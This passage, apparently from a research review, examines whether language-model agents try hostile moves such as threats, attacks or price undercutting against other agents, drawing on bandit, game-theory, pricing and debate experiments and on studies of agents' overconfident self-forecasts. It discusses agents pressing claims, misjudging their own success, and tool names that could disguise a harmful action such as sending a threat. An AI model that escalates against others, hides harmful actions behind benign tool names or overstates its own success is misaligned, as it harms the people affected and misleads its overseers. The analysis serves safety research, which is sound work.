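A greedy agent that starts with very high estimates for every action will try them all, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes as a useful heuristic. The language models behaved as if they started with high estimates only for options with good names, and with estimates so low for options with bad names that a mediocre reward elsewhere was enough to keep those untried. This selective optimism reduces exploration because the agent stops searching after a satisfactory first reward.

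This interpretation is based on the models' choices. The researchers measured regret and counted the arms that each model tried, but they didn't fit an uncertainty bonus or ask the models what reward they expected from each arm. The results therefore don't show whether the models' probability estimates are optimistic.

### Names for moves against other agents

The semantic bandit contains no other agents, so applying its results to hostile moves is an inference. A threat or an attack normally has a name with bad associations. If the results carry over, a model would tend not to try such a move while another option works tolerably well. That would count against the worry that agents try risky moves because the moves are untested.

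Experiments with two-player games give this some support. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play it against copies of themselves. With a neutral description of the game and moves called Cooperate and Defect, the models cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds. When the researchers changed only the names of the moves, to Circle and Square, cooperation fell to between 36% and 72%. The results of *GT-HarmBench* (2026) are consistent with these. Its models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas when given only payoffs and no story, and adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story also made them more self-interested.

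Names may restrain models only weakly, however. The models in the first of these experiments answered without reasoning. When the three larger ones reasoned step by step first, they cooperated in fewer than a quarter of rounds on average, even with the moves called Cooperate and Defect. When they reasoned in a private scratchpad instead, they cooperated more often but still far from always, and the results varied widely between runs. Some studies, such as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), avoid the influence of names by labelling the moves with neutral letters drawn at random. This isolates the effect of the payoffs, but it also removes any restraint that a word like "attack" might provide in practice.

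A harmful move can also have a harmless name. Agents often act through software tools, and whoever writes a tool's name and description chooses its associations. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some tools over equivalent ones, and suggests that training on human preferences may have rewarded certain phrasings. An agent might be more willing to try a tool that sends a threat if it is called "resolve dispute" than if it is called "send threat". Austin and colleagues warn that someone could use names to manipulate a model's behaviour.

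After negative rewards, Qwen3 tried even the arm called "Lowest Reward" in nearly every run. This suggests that an agent may be most likely to try moves it had passed over because of their names when its usual methods keep failing and its scaffold reports each failure as a loss. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a harmless method that keeps failing and a hostile one it hasn't tried, and varying only whether the failures are reported as small gains or as losses.

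## Whether models' estimates and updates are optimistic

In the semantic bandit, models behaved as if they expected high rewards from well-named options, but nobody asked them what they expected. Other researchers have asked models for probabilities, or fitted formulas to how models learn from wins and losses. These experiments concern optimistic belief and optimistic updating, the two kinds of optimism that don't involve seeking uncertainty.

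Models clearly overestimate their chances of success on programming tasks, but the evidence that they are optimistic in general is much weaker than it first appears. The evidence on updating comes from old models and shows them staying with what they had already chosen, which is close to the opposite of exploring.

### Asking about success and failure separately

It is hard to tell whether a probability estimate is too hopeful when nobody knows the right answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to get round this by asking models two questions about the same short story. In one story, a student is preparing for an exam and finds some topics less familiar than others. One question asks for the probability that the student passes, and the other for the probability that the student doesn't. The answers should add up to 100%. If $s^+$ is the answer about the good outcome and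 $s^-$ the answer about the bad one, the *skew* is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

A model's score is its average skew over 60 stories. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. In their example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The second answer implies an 85% chance of success, so the skew is 70 − 85 = −15. If the model had given failure a 45% chance, the skew would be 70 − 55 = +15.

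Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. When a story stated the probability, for example that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model answered consistently and the skew was zero. The inconsistency therefore arises when a model has to judge the probability itself.

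The result doesn't depend much on who the story is about. In the models the researchers checked, changing the subject from a stranger to "you" or a close friend moved the skew by less than two points.

### High answers are not always hopeful answers

The labels in the startup example look the wrong way round. A 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure sounds promising, yet it counts as pessimistic, and tripling the chance of failure makes the model an optimist. Rearranging the formula shows why:

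$$\text{Skew} = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

Swapping the two answers doesn't change the skew, so a model that gives success 45% and failure 70% also has a skew of +15. The skew measures whether a model gives high or low probabilities to whatever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama argue that their design separates optimism from a tendency to agree, but a model that leans towards "yes" on both questions would get a positive skew without being optimistic. A model that gave every startup a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would have a skew of zero.

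A better guide to hopefulness is to average the stated chance of success with the chance implied by the answer about failure. The numbers needed for this are available for six models, from a smaller set of runs:

| Model | Success, % | Failure, % | Skew | Combined chance of success, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
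| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The skews span 21 points, but the combined estimates span only five. Sonnet, classed as a pessimist, has a combined estimate about as optimistic as those of Haiku and Gemini Pro, classed as optimists. Haiku and Gemini Pro put the chance of success below 50% and the chance of failure above it, which is how Cho and Koshiyama define pessimism. None of the six models meets their definition of classical optimism, with success above 50% and failure below. They do recognise the problem for GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to inflating both answers.

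The stories are invented and have no true probabilities, so a combined estimate of 50% might be too optimistic or too pessimistic. *OptimismBench* can therefore measure whether a model is consistent, but not whether it is accurate.

A pilot with seven models and ten stories asked for recommendations instead of probabilities. Each model rated separately how strongly it would recommend an action and its alternative. Six of the seven had negative skews, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. But by the same arithmetic, Llama 3.3's skew of −69.6 means its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 100, so it didn't strongly recommend either acting or not acting.

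The details of a story affected the models' estimates more than any general optimism or pessimism did. Compared with one sentence of bad news, one sentence of good news raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. This suggests that an agent's view of an untested move will depend more on how the prompt describes the move than on the model's average optimism.

### What post-training changes

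The skew is still useful for finding out where a tendency comes from. Companies first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, a stage called *post-training*. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the skew by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family.

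The two models in a pair share a design and a first stage of training, so post-training is the likely cause of the shift. The Llama figures are slightly less reliable, because the two larger base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta rewarded helpfulness while Alibaba put more weight on truthfulness, but they haven't tested this. Given what the skew measures, a simpler description is that Llama's post-training made it give higher probabilities to whatever it was asked about. Qwen's post-training didn't consistently make the models more coherent either. The largest went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but the smallest went from −12.4 to −21.4.

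### Forecasts of their own success

Researchers can test what an agent expects from its own actions by letting it try and comparing its forecast with the result. Stories about students and startups provide little evidence of those expectations.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files in a real codebase. One copy of a model did the task, and a second copy, which could read the files but not run any code, estimated the probability of success. The second copy made its estimate before the work began, after the work was finished, or after the work was finished and it had been told to look for bugs first.

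| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the forecasts are far too high, and they barely distinguish successes from failures. Random guessing would rate a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 50% of the time. GPT's forecasts after the work did so 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%. The forecasts made beforehand did slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

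Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's work higher than Gemini's.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence on easier tasks too. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and switched off any built-in reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task before answering. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

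This is the best evidence that models have optimistic beliefs, but how overconfident a model looks can depend on the tasks. A model that always forecasts about a 70% chance of success will look badly overconfident on tasks it mostly fails and well calibrated on tasks it solves 70% of the time. The weak link between forecasts and results in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues suggests that something similar happened there. Barkan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' confidence depended less on a question's difficulty than people's confidence did. If so, a model will be most overconfident where its chances are worst, which probably includes ambitious actions it has never tried. Programming tasks have no opponent, however, so they don't show how confident a model would be of beating one.

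Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped, sometimes because it found a real one. In one task, a library catalogue's search results had to include a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. But on average, GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones, so the instruction didn't make it better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for the bad patches, though the difference was not statistically significant.

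How confidence changes during a task is less clear. Kaddour and colleagues also showed the second copy the unfinished work. Claude's forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much on tasks that eventually succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop did not help identify which tasks would fail.

Barkan and colleagues found the reverse with several Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked. They used a different set of programming tasks and asked the working model itself for its estimate after every step. The results may differ because a separate copy reading the record is more critical than the model doing the work, but this is a guess, since the two experiments also used different Claude models. Models with built-in reasoning did no better than the others at forecasting their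 own success.

### Whether failure corrects the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models that overestimate themselves learn from their mistakes. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. A model that declined earned nothing. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them.

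Optimism costs a model money because it could have declined the contracts it fails. A model that believes its chance of success is 70% expects to gain 40 cents from each contract, so it accepts them all. If the true chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose because it turned down the tasks it was less sure of. It hadn't become any better at telling which tasks it could solve.

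Sonnet 3.5's stated forecasts fell much less than its willingness to accept. On average, it still forecast a better than 50% chance of success, even though it had failed about half of the time. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the model is averse to risk and accepts only when the odds are better than even. Many of the larger models also grew more cautious in their choices while their forecasts stayed optimistic. More capable models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

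The experiment recorded both the models' forecasts and their choices. Given their forecasts, the models chose roughly as a rational, somewhat risk-averse agent would. Overconfidence is therefore enough to explain why they accepted so much unfamiliar work at the start, without assuming an uncertainty bonus. But accepting a contract was also the only way to learn its result, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure how much the models valued that information.

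This only partly eases the worry about other agents. Some overconfident models become more cautious after a few failures, but only if the failures appear in the prompt. By then, the first failure may already have hurt someone.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

GPT-4.1 may have failed to adjust because it discounted its failures in particular, or because it learned little from any result. Telling these apart requires estimating separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Models also don't reliably update in the right direction. In another part of *OptimismBench*, models saw increasingly strong evidence for or against an outcome, and in roughly 30% of the comparisons their estimates did not follow the expected order.

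*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) fitted the two learning rates to the choices of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. The model visited four casinos 24 times each. Each casino had two slot machines, which paid 50 cents with a probability of either 25% or 75%, and otherwise nothing. The fitted rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. People show the same asymmetry in this task, but less strongly.

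If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, these rates would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.935 after a win. A loss would then lower it only to 0.935 − 0.10 × 0.935, or about 0.84. If both rates were 0.5, the same win and loss would leave the estimate at 0.375.

If the other machine is untried and also starts at 0.5, a greedy agent with equal rates of 0.5 would switch after that one loss. With Claude's rates, it would take six losses in a row to bring the estimate below 0.5. Even on a machine that wins only a quarter of the time, fewer than a fifth of wins are followed by six straight losses. The agent's estimate for that machine would hover around 0.74, about three times its true win rate. An early win therefore tends to keep the agent from trying the other machine.

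Schubert and colleagues then told the model what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. The model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, the reverse of its pattern for the chosen machine. People show the same reversal. Both biases favour staying with the chosen machine.

In a third version, some of the results in the prompt came from visits when "someone else" had played. The model learned about equally from that player's wins and losses, but learned more from its own wins (0.35) than from its own losses (0.08). It is a large extrapolation from slot machines to agents that deal with one another, but if the pattern held there, a record of another agent's failed threat might discourage an agent more than its own failed threat would.

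### Optimism or habit

The fitted formula has no term for repeating a choice out of habit. A player with this habit will often stay with a machine after a loss, which may produce a low fitted learning rate for losses. The other two results don't rule out habit as the explanation, because such a player will also seem to ignore good news about the alternative, and its habit needn't affect what it learns from someone else's choices.

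Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could have produced the learning rates, but say experiments on people haven't yet supported the rival explanations. Later models often repeat themselves, as in the planet task, so an obvious check would be to add a repetition term like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

Schubert and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks from scratch on two-armed bandits with random odds. These networks earned more than people or Claude, and their fitted learning rates showed the same asymmetry. Since the networks had never read any human text, a reward for good results is enough to produce the pattern without imitation of people.

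Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be a rational way to play these games. But this also makes the learning rates a poor guide to belief. They note that this kind of training produces learners close to the Bayesian optimum on similar tasks, and such a learner doesn't overestimate its options on average. If the formula still gives such a learner "optimistic" learning rates, those rates may describe how firmly it sticks to a choice rather than how good it expects that choice to be.

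Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the four-casino task on their 35 models and measured optimism as the learning rate for good surprises minus the rate for bad ones. For Claude 1.3, the rates above give a difference of 0.77. Of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail, all but Google's text-bison had a very strong optimism bias. All seven also did well on the task, so the bias can't have hurt their performance much.

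Claude 1.3 and the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier and named a machine without reasoning first, so their learning rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current agents. If a current agent did learn this way, the outcome of its first hostile move would affect whether it made more. After one failure, its estimate of how well such moves work would drop only from 0.5 to 0.45, but a greedy agent would then prefer any peaceful method it rated at 0.5. After one success, the estimate would be 0.935, and the agent might keep making threats through several failures in a row.

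## Repeated games and contests with other agents

The overconfident forecasts and lopsided learning rates in the last section come from tasks without an opponent. An opponent can change its behaviour in response to a test, which undermines the reasoning behind UCB.

An average of past rewards is a good estimate of future rewards only while the process behind them stays the same. If a rival backed down ten times and has since decided to resist, the average is still high. A rival who can predict when an agent will experiment can also prepare for it. The experiment may also change the rival's behavior, because a rival may answer a threat with one of its own.

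### Two optimists in one game

Suppose two agents meet repeatedly over a shared resource, and each either yields or presses its claim. Yielding gives a reward of 2 whatever the other agent does. Pressing gives 5 if the other yields and −5 if both press. Neither agent knows these rewards in advance, and each sees only the reward it receives.

Both agents use UCB1, which picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus. Rewards span 10 points instead of the usual 1, so the bonus is ten times larger. Each agent first yields once, then presses once.

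| Round | Index for yielding | Index for pressing | Both agents | Reward to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | – | Yield | 2 |
| 2 | – | – | Press | −5 |
| 3 | 13.77 | 6.77 | Yield | 2 |
| 4 | 12.48 | 9.82 | Yield | 2 |
| 5 | 11.61 | 11.65 | Press | −5 |
| 6 | 12.36 | 7.69 | Yield | 2 |

By round 5 each agent has yielded three times and pressed once, so the bonus for pressing outweighs its average of −5. They collide again in that round, then seven more times in the first 100 rounds (in rounds 11, 17, 26, 36, 49, 64 and 82). Each agent earns 137 points over those 100 rounds, compared with 200 if both had always yielded. The collisions become rarer but never stop, because UCB1's bonus for an option grows slowly while the agent doesn't choose it.

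Each agent's average for pressing stays at −5 throughout, although the other agent yields in 91 of the 100 rounds and pressing alone in any of them would have scored 5. Because the agents are identical, they test pressing in the same rounds, and every test fails.

Two greedy agents that start the same way collide in round 2 and never press again, because pressing earned them −5 and not pressing earned them 2. Each finishes with 193 points. In this game, the uncertainty bonus causes all the conflict after round 2.

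The result is different when a UCB1 agent meets a greedy one. The greedy agent stops pressing after round 2, so when the UCB1 agent presses again in round 5, it gets 5 points. The UCB1 agent presses in about three quarters of the first 100 rounds. An explorer whose partner has learned to back down takes the resource without a fight.

An agent with a negative uncertainty bonus would subtract the same amounts. After round 2 its index would be −9.77 for yielding and −16.77 for pressing, and the gap would widen as it yielded more often, so it would never press again. If nothing forced it to try each option once, it would probably not have pressed at all. But if the other agent had yielded in round 2, pressing would have an index of −6.77, higher than the index for yielding, and the agent would keep pressing for as long as the other agent kept yielding. A negative bonus makes an agent favor the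 options it knows, which could include a threat that has worked before.

### Randomised play

The game above is a small case of an *adversarial bandit*, in which the rewards can change from round to round in any way, including in response to what the agent has done. No deterministic rule can guarantee low regret here. Suppose there are two options, and an opponent who knows the agent's rule always puts a loss of 10 on the option the agent is about to choose and 0 on the other. The agent loses 10 every round. At least one option had the loss in no more than half of the rounds, so an agent that always chose it would have lost at most 5 per round on average. The agent's regret therefore grows by at least 5 per round on average. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin loses only 5 per round on average, as long as the opponent can't see the coin.

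*Exp3* is the standard algorithm for this setting. It keeps a running score $G_a$ for each option $a$ and chooses at random, favouring high scores:

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(\eta\, G_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\eta\, G_b)}, \qquad G_a \leftarrow G_a + \frac{r}{p_a} \ \text{ for the option just chosen}$$

η controls how quickly the agent commits. Dividing the reward $r$ by the probability $p_a$ corrects for how rarely the agent tries an option. If the agent presses with probability 0.1 and wins a reward of 1 (rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1), the score for pressing rises by 10. The agent sees that reward only one time in ten, so counting it ten times over makes the scores right on average.

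Exp3 explores by continuing to choose at random, without an uncertainty bonus, and its regret guarantee holds whatever the other players do. *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) gives a regret bound for Exp3 proportional to √(TK log K) over T rounds with K options. Hedge, a similar algorithm that receives the payoff of every option after each round, has a bound proportional to √(T log K). With 100 options, Exp3's bound is ten times as large because it receives only the payoff of the option it chose.

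Agents that randomise still collide in the game above. If the other agent presses 30% of the time, pressing and yielding both earn an average of 2 points, so two agents that each press at random 30% of the time have no reason to change. They collide in 9% of rounds, as often as the two UCB1 agents did in the first 100 rounds. Unlike the UCB1 agents, each also presses successfully in 21% of rounds, which brings its average back up to 2 points per round.

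Optimism and randomness can also be combined. The algorithm that Sessa and colleagues propose uses the other players' observed actions and its own reward to compute an optimistic estimate for every option, tried or not. It then passes these estimates to a randomised rule such as Hedge. In games with 30 actions per player, it had lower regret than a version of Exp3. It relies on similar combinations of actions having similar payoffs, so that each round also provides evidence about moves the agent didn't make. This gives the agent less need to make a threat in order to learn about its effects.

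### What regret rewards in a game

Park and colleagues, who reran the five-armed bandit discussed earlier, mainly studied regret in changing environments and repeated games. In a game, regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the other players actually made. Each of the UCB1 agents above earned 137 points. Always pressing would have earned 410 against the other agent's 91 yields and nine presses, so each agent has a regret of 273.

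The greedy agents have a higher regret, 297, although they fought once instead of nine times and earned more. Regret counts every round in which both agents yielded as a missed chance to take the resource. The benchmark also normally leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different play, but that makes no difference in this game, because an opponent using UCB1 or the greedy rule gets −5 whenever it presses and would make the same moves against an agent that always pressed. Low regret therefore suggests that an agent learns well, but not that it shows restraint.

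An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which no finite experiment can prove. Park and colleagues therefore use two statistical tests. One checks whether the average regret per round keeps falling. If it falls in 18 of 24 steps, for example, their formula gives a p-value of about 0.01 against the hypothesis of no downward pattern. The other fits a line to log regret against log time, and a slope below 1 indicates that regret is growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

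Passing the first test is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent whose regret after t rounds is 5 + 0.3t has an average regret of 0.3 + 5/t. That average falls every round, so the agent passes, even though it never stops losing 0.3 per round.

### GPT-4 with full feedback

Park and colleagues had models play six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each. They added 50 three-player and 50 four-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. They compared the models with two no-regret algorithms. *Follow-the-regularized-leader* favours the option with the best total so far but keeps its probabilities from becoming too extreme. *Follow-the-perturbed-leader* adds random noise to the totals and picks the option with the best result.

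In most games, GPT-4 and several other models passed the tests for slow-growing regret, often with lower regret than the two algorithms. GPT-4 occasionally had negative regret, meaning it did better than any single fixed action would have. The weaker models did worse in a related set of tests without opponents.

None of this required exploration. The researchers didn't show the models the table of payoffs, but after each round they told each model what each of its actions would have earned against the other players' strategies. In the game above, an agent with this feedback could yield in round 1 and immediately learn, without pressing, that pressing would have earned 5. The results show that GPT-4 could exploit a record of an opponent's behaviour, but not whether it would provoke an opponent to get one.

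Some of the tests without opponents show what happens when past averages no longer predict losses. In one, two options alternated between a loss of 10 and a loss of 0 for a while, and then one of them always had a loss of 10. GPT-4 did better than both algorithms when it saw the raw history and much worse than both when it saw only totals. In the 2024 bandit test, by contrast, summaries helped. Totals are enough when the odds are fixed, but they hide the order of events, which is the only clue that the odds have changed. An agent facing a rival who adapts may therefore do better with the raw history.

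GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo failed on two harder sequences. In the first, a good option and a bad option swapped places every round, with enough noise to obscure the pattern. In the second, Park and colleagues waited for the model to state its probabilities and then put a loss of 10 on the option it favoured, as the opponent described above does. For both sequences, they could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. GPT-4 had easily handled a cleaner alternating sequence by spotting the pattern. It therefore seems to do well against predictable opponents but badly against those that can anticipate its choices.

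Park and colleagues explain the successes with a hypothetical model of training. People choose roughly in line with past results, and a language model that learns to predict such choices could behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader. Park and colleagues don't know what data GPT-4 was trained on, so the explanation remains untested.

They also propose training a model to reduce its regret on sequences of losses. This objective, *regret-loss*, doesn't require examples of the right action, as ordinary training does. For a very simple network, they prove that minimising it can lead to follow-the-regularized-leader. When networks were trained this way, their regret also grew slowly on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed. But regret counts only the agent's own losses, so in the game above this training would favour pressing against an opponent that usually yields, regardless of what the opponent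 loses.

### Learning what an opponent will do

An agent that sees only part of what happens in a game can't always learn the rest by exploring. In a slot-machine problem, it can test every machine as often as it likes. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) points out that in a game the learner chooses only its own moves, and an opponent can withhold some of its moves or make them rarely. For example, a rival can hide how it would respond to a threat by behaving mildly until the threat matters. The paper proves that a learner that sees its own payoffs and the opponent's moves can still do well in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee covers the learner's reward, so it doesn't imply that the learner finds out how the opponent would behave in every case.

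*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a more favorable theoretical case, arguing that reasoning models learn their opponents' strategies from the history of play and eventually respond to them as well as possible. But this conclusion covers only the path that play takes, so two agents that always yield could satisfy it without finding out what happens when one of them doesn't.

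*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether models use what they know about an opponent. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B played games in which each player had two possible moves, against an opponent that chose each move with a fixed probability. The prompt contained the full payoff table and the history of play, so there was again nothing to explore. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified the opponent's strategy more accurately than the model did when asked directly.

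The models then made poor use of this information. Choosing the best response to the strategy that the classifier found would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. Part of the problem was that they preferred one of the two letters that labelled the moves. They had to answer with only a letter, so they might have done better with room to reason first. Still, an aggressive move by a model like these could be a mistake rather than exploration, as with GPT-4's arithmetic errors on bandits.

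*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares language models with Exp3, but the comparison does not settle whether they explore less than standard learners. In each of 40 rounds, 18 agents chose routes through a shared network. With the prompt format that worked best, the language models switched routes far less often than Exp3 or an algorithm with full feedback, and in one of the two games they earned about the same. Exp3 ran with an exploration rate of 0.75, which in the usual version makes three quarters of its choices purely random, so almost any agent would switch less often.

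### Sellers that undercut each other

The experiments most relevant to the worry about other agents study pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly sell an identical product. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and sellers with equal prices split them. Undercutting is the aggressive move, since it takes the rival's sales and may start a price war. Most standard algorithms, including Exp3, eventually drive prices close to cost.

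Two UCB learners, by contrast, were still pricing at 0.93 after 10 million periods, on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest allowed price). One possible reason is the synchrony seen in the worked game. If two identical learners test the same prices at the same time, each mostly sees what happens when prices match, and matching at the highest price is most profitable. The same optimism that produced collisions in one game may therefore keep prices high in another. UCB learners usually ended up pricing near cost when they faced a different algorithm, which fits this explanation.

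Bichler and colleagues ran language models as two main kinds of agent. A *price-watching* agent sets a price every period after reading the raw history, including the rival's prices. A *profit-only* agent never sees the rival's prices. Every 25 periods it gets a summary of its own results and assigns a probability to each price, and a program draws prices from those probabilities until the next update. The profit-only agent faces roughly a bandit problem, because it has to try a price to learn what that price earns.

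Profit-only language-model agents took 71% to 72% of total profit over 2,000 periods against Exp3, UCB and two other learning algorithms. The agents learned faster and profited mainly by undercutting the high prices that the algorithms were still trying at random.

To find out how the profit-only agents search, the researchers fitted a rule that scores each price $k$ on a ladder of prices:

$$S_k = v_k - \beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k - \beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k - m)_+$$

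Here $v_k$ is the recent profit at that price, $\phi_k$ is its record of failures and $m$ is the price the agent has lately used most. The last term penalises only prices above $m$. The full rule also keeps much of the agent's previous behaviour from one update to the next. It reproduced the agents' final prices better than any alternative the researchers tried. The fitted penalty for failures was close to zero, while the penalty on higher prices explained why the agents drifted downwards.

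This is the closest thing to a measurement of probing against a live opponent, and it shows caution, with only small tests of higher prices. But the formula has no term for how often the agent has tried a price, so it can't show an uncertainty bonus, positive or negative. The agent was also cautious about moves that might lose it sales, which didn't stop it from undercutting.

Price-watching agents appear to consider how rivals will respond. When two of them competed, prices stayed high, and an agent sometimes turned down a profitable undercut because, according to its written plan, the rival would respond with lower prices. Phrases about the rival's reactions, such as avoiding a price war, appeared in 94% of their plans and in 34% of the profit-only agents' plans. When the researchers varied one feature at a time, how often plans discussed the rival depended on the information in the prompt.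 With raw histories and visible rival prices, at least 96% of plans did so, whether the agent gave one price or a set of probabilities. With summaries and hidden prices, 6% or fewer did. Bichler and colleagues caution that written plans may not show how the model decides.

A model may therefore treat the same rival as an opponent who can retaliate or as a source of random rewards, depending on what its scaffold shows it. Summaries of the agent's own results, which helped GPT-4 in the five-button task, leave out the evidence that there is an opponent. In the pricing game, this omission made agents more willing to undercut. Less undercutting hurt buyers, who kept only 15% of the possible gains from trade when two price-watching agents competed, compared with 95% when two profit-only agents did.

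Agents that hold back from cutting prices can also be exploited. An algorithm with full feedback priced one or two steps below a price-watching agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods. Another price-watching agent faced a language model that gave probabilities every period and could also see its rival's prices. The price-watching agent kept its price at the maximum for the last 100 periods, and the language model undercut it by one step in a third of them.

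With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and no reasoning, two price-setting agents, one with a raw history and one with a summary, held the maximum price almost throughout and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, prices remained high, but one agent took 96% of the profit near the end. Reasoning may help a model find a profitable way to undercut, but each condition was run only once, and turning on reasoning also changed the sampling temperature.

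### When both sides expect to win

An agent can start a conflict without an uncertainty bonus. In the game with a shared resource, pressing earns 10p − 5 points on average, where p is the probability that the other agent yields. Yielding earns 2 points, so pressing is better whenever p is above 0.7. If two agents each put the chance at 75%, both will press and collide.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured this kind of mutual confidence. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 debated policy questions in pairs, and after each of three speeches every model privately estimated its probability of winning. In 60 debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or higher.

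| Condition | After opening speech | After final speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies, each seeing the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be so confident. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because neither side had seen the other's latest speech when it bet, and two well-calibrated debaters with different information can both put their chances above 50%. But one side wins each debate, so accurate forecasts have to average 50% over many debates. Debates between copies of the same model are the clearest test, since neither side can be the stronger model, and the average forecast in those was about 25 points too high by the end.

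The rise is arguably more worrying than the starting level. People also start out overconfident, with an average of 65% in an earlier study of college debaters, but the models became more confident after reading the arguments against them. If a model's confidence behaved the same way in a standoff, two copies would start at 64%, below the 70% needed to press in the game above, and pass 70% as they argued. This is only an illustration, since persuading a judge is different from making a rival back down, and the debating models could not withdraw and had nothing real to lose.

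Simple prompts reduced the escalation. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise in confidence to about 3 points, although confidence still started at 67%. Telling models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, when it was a copy of the same model, cut the rise to 6.7 points. Reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others. Prasad and Nguyen could not check the forecasts against reliable results because their AI judges often disagreed.

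### Buyers that take the first offer

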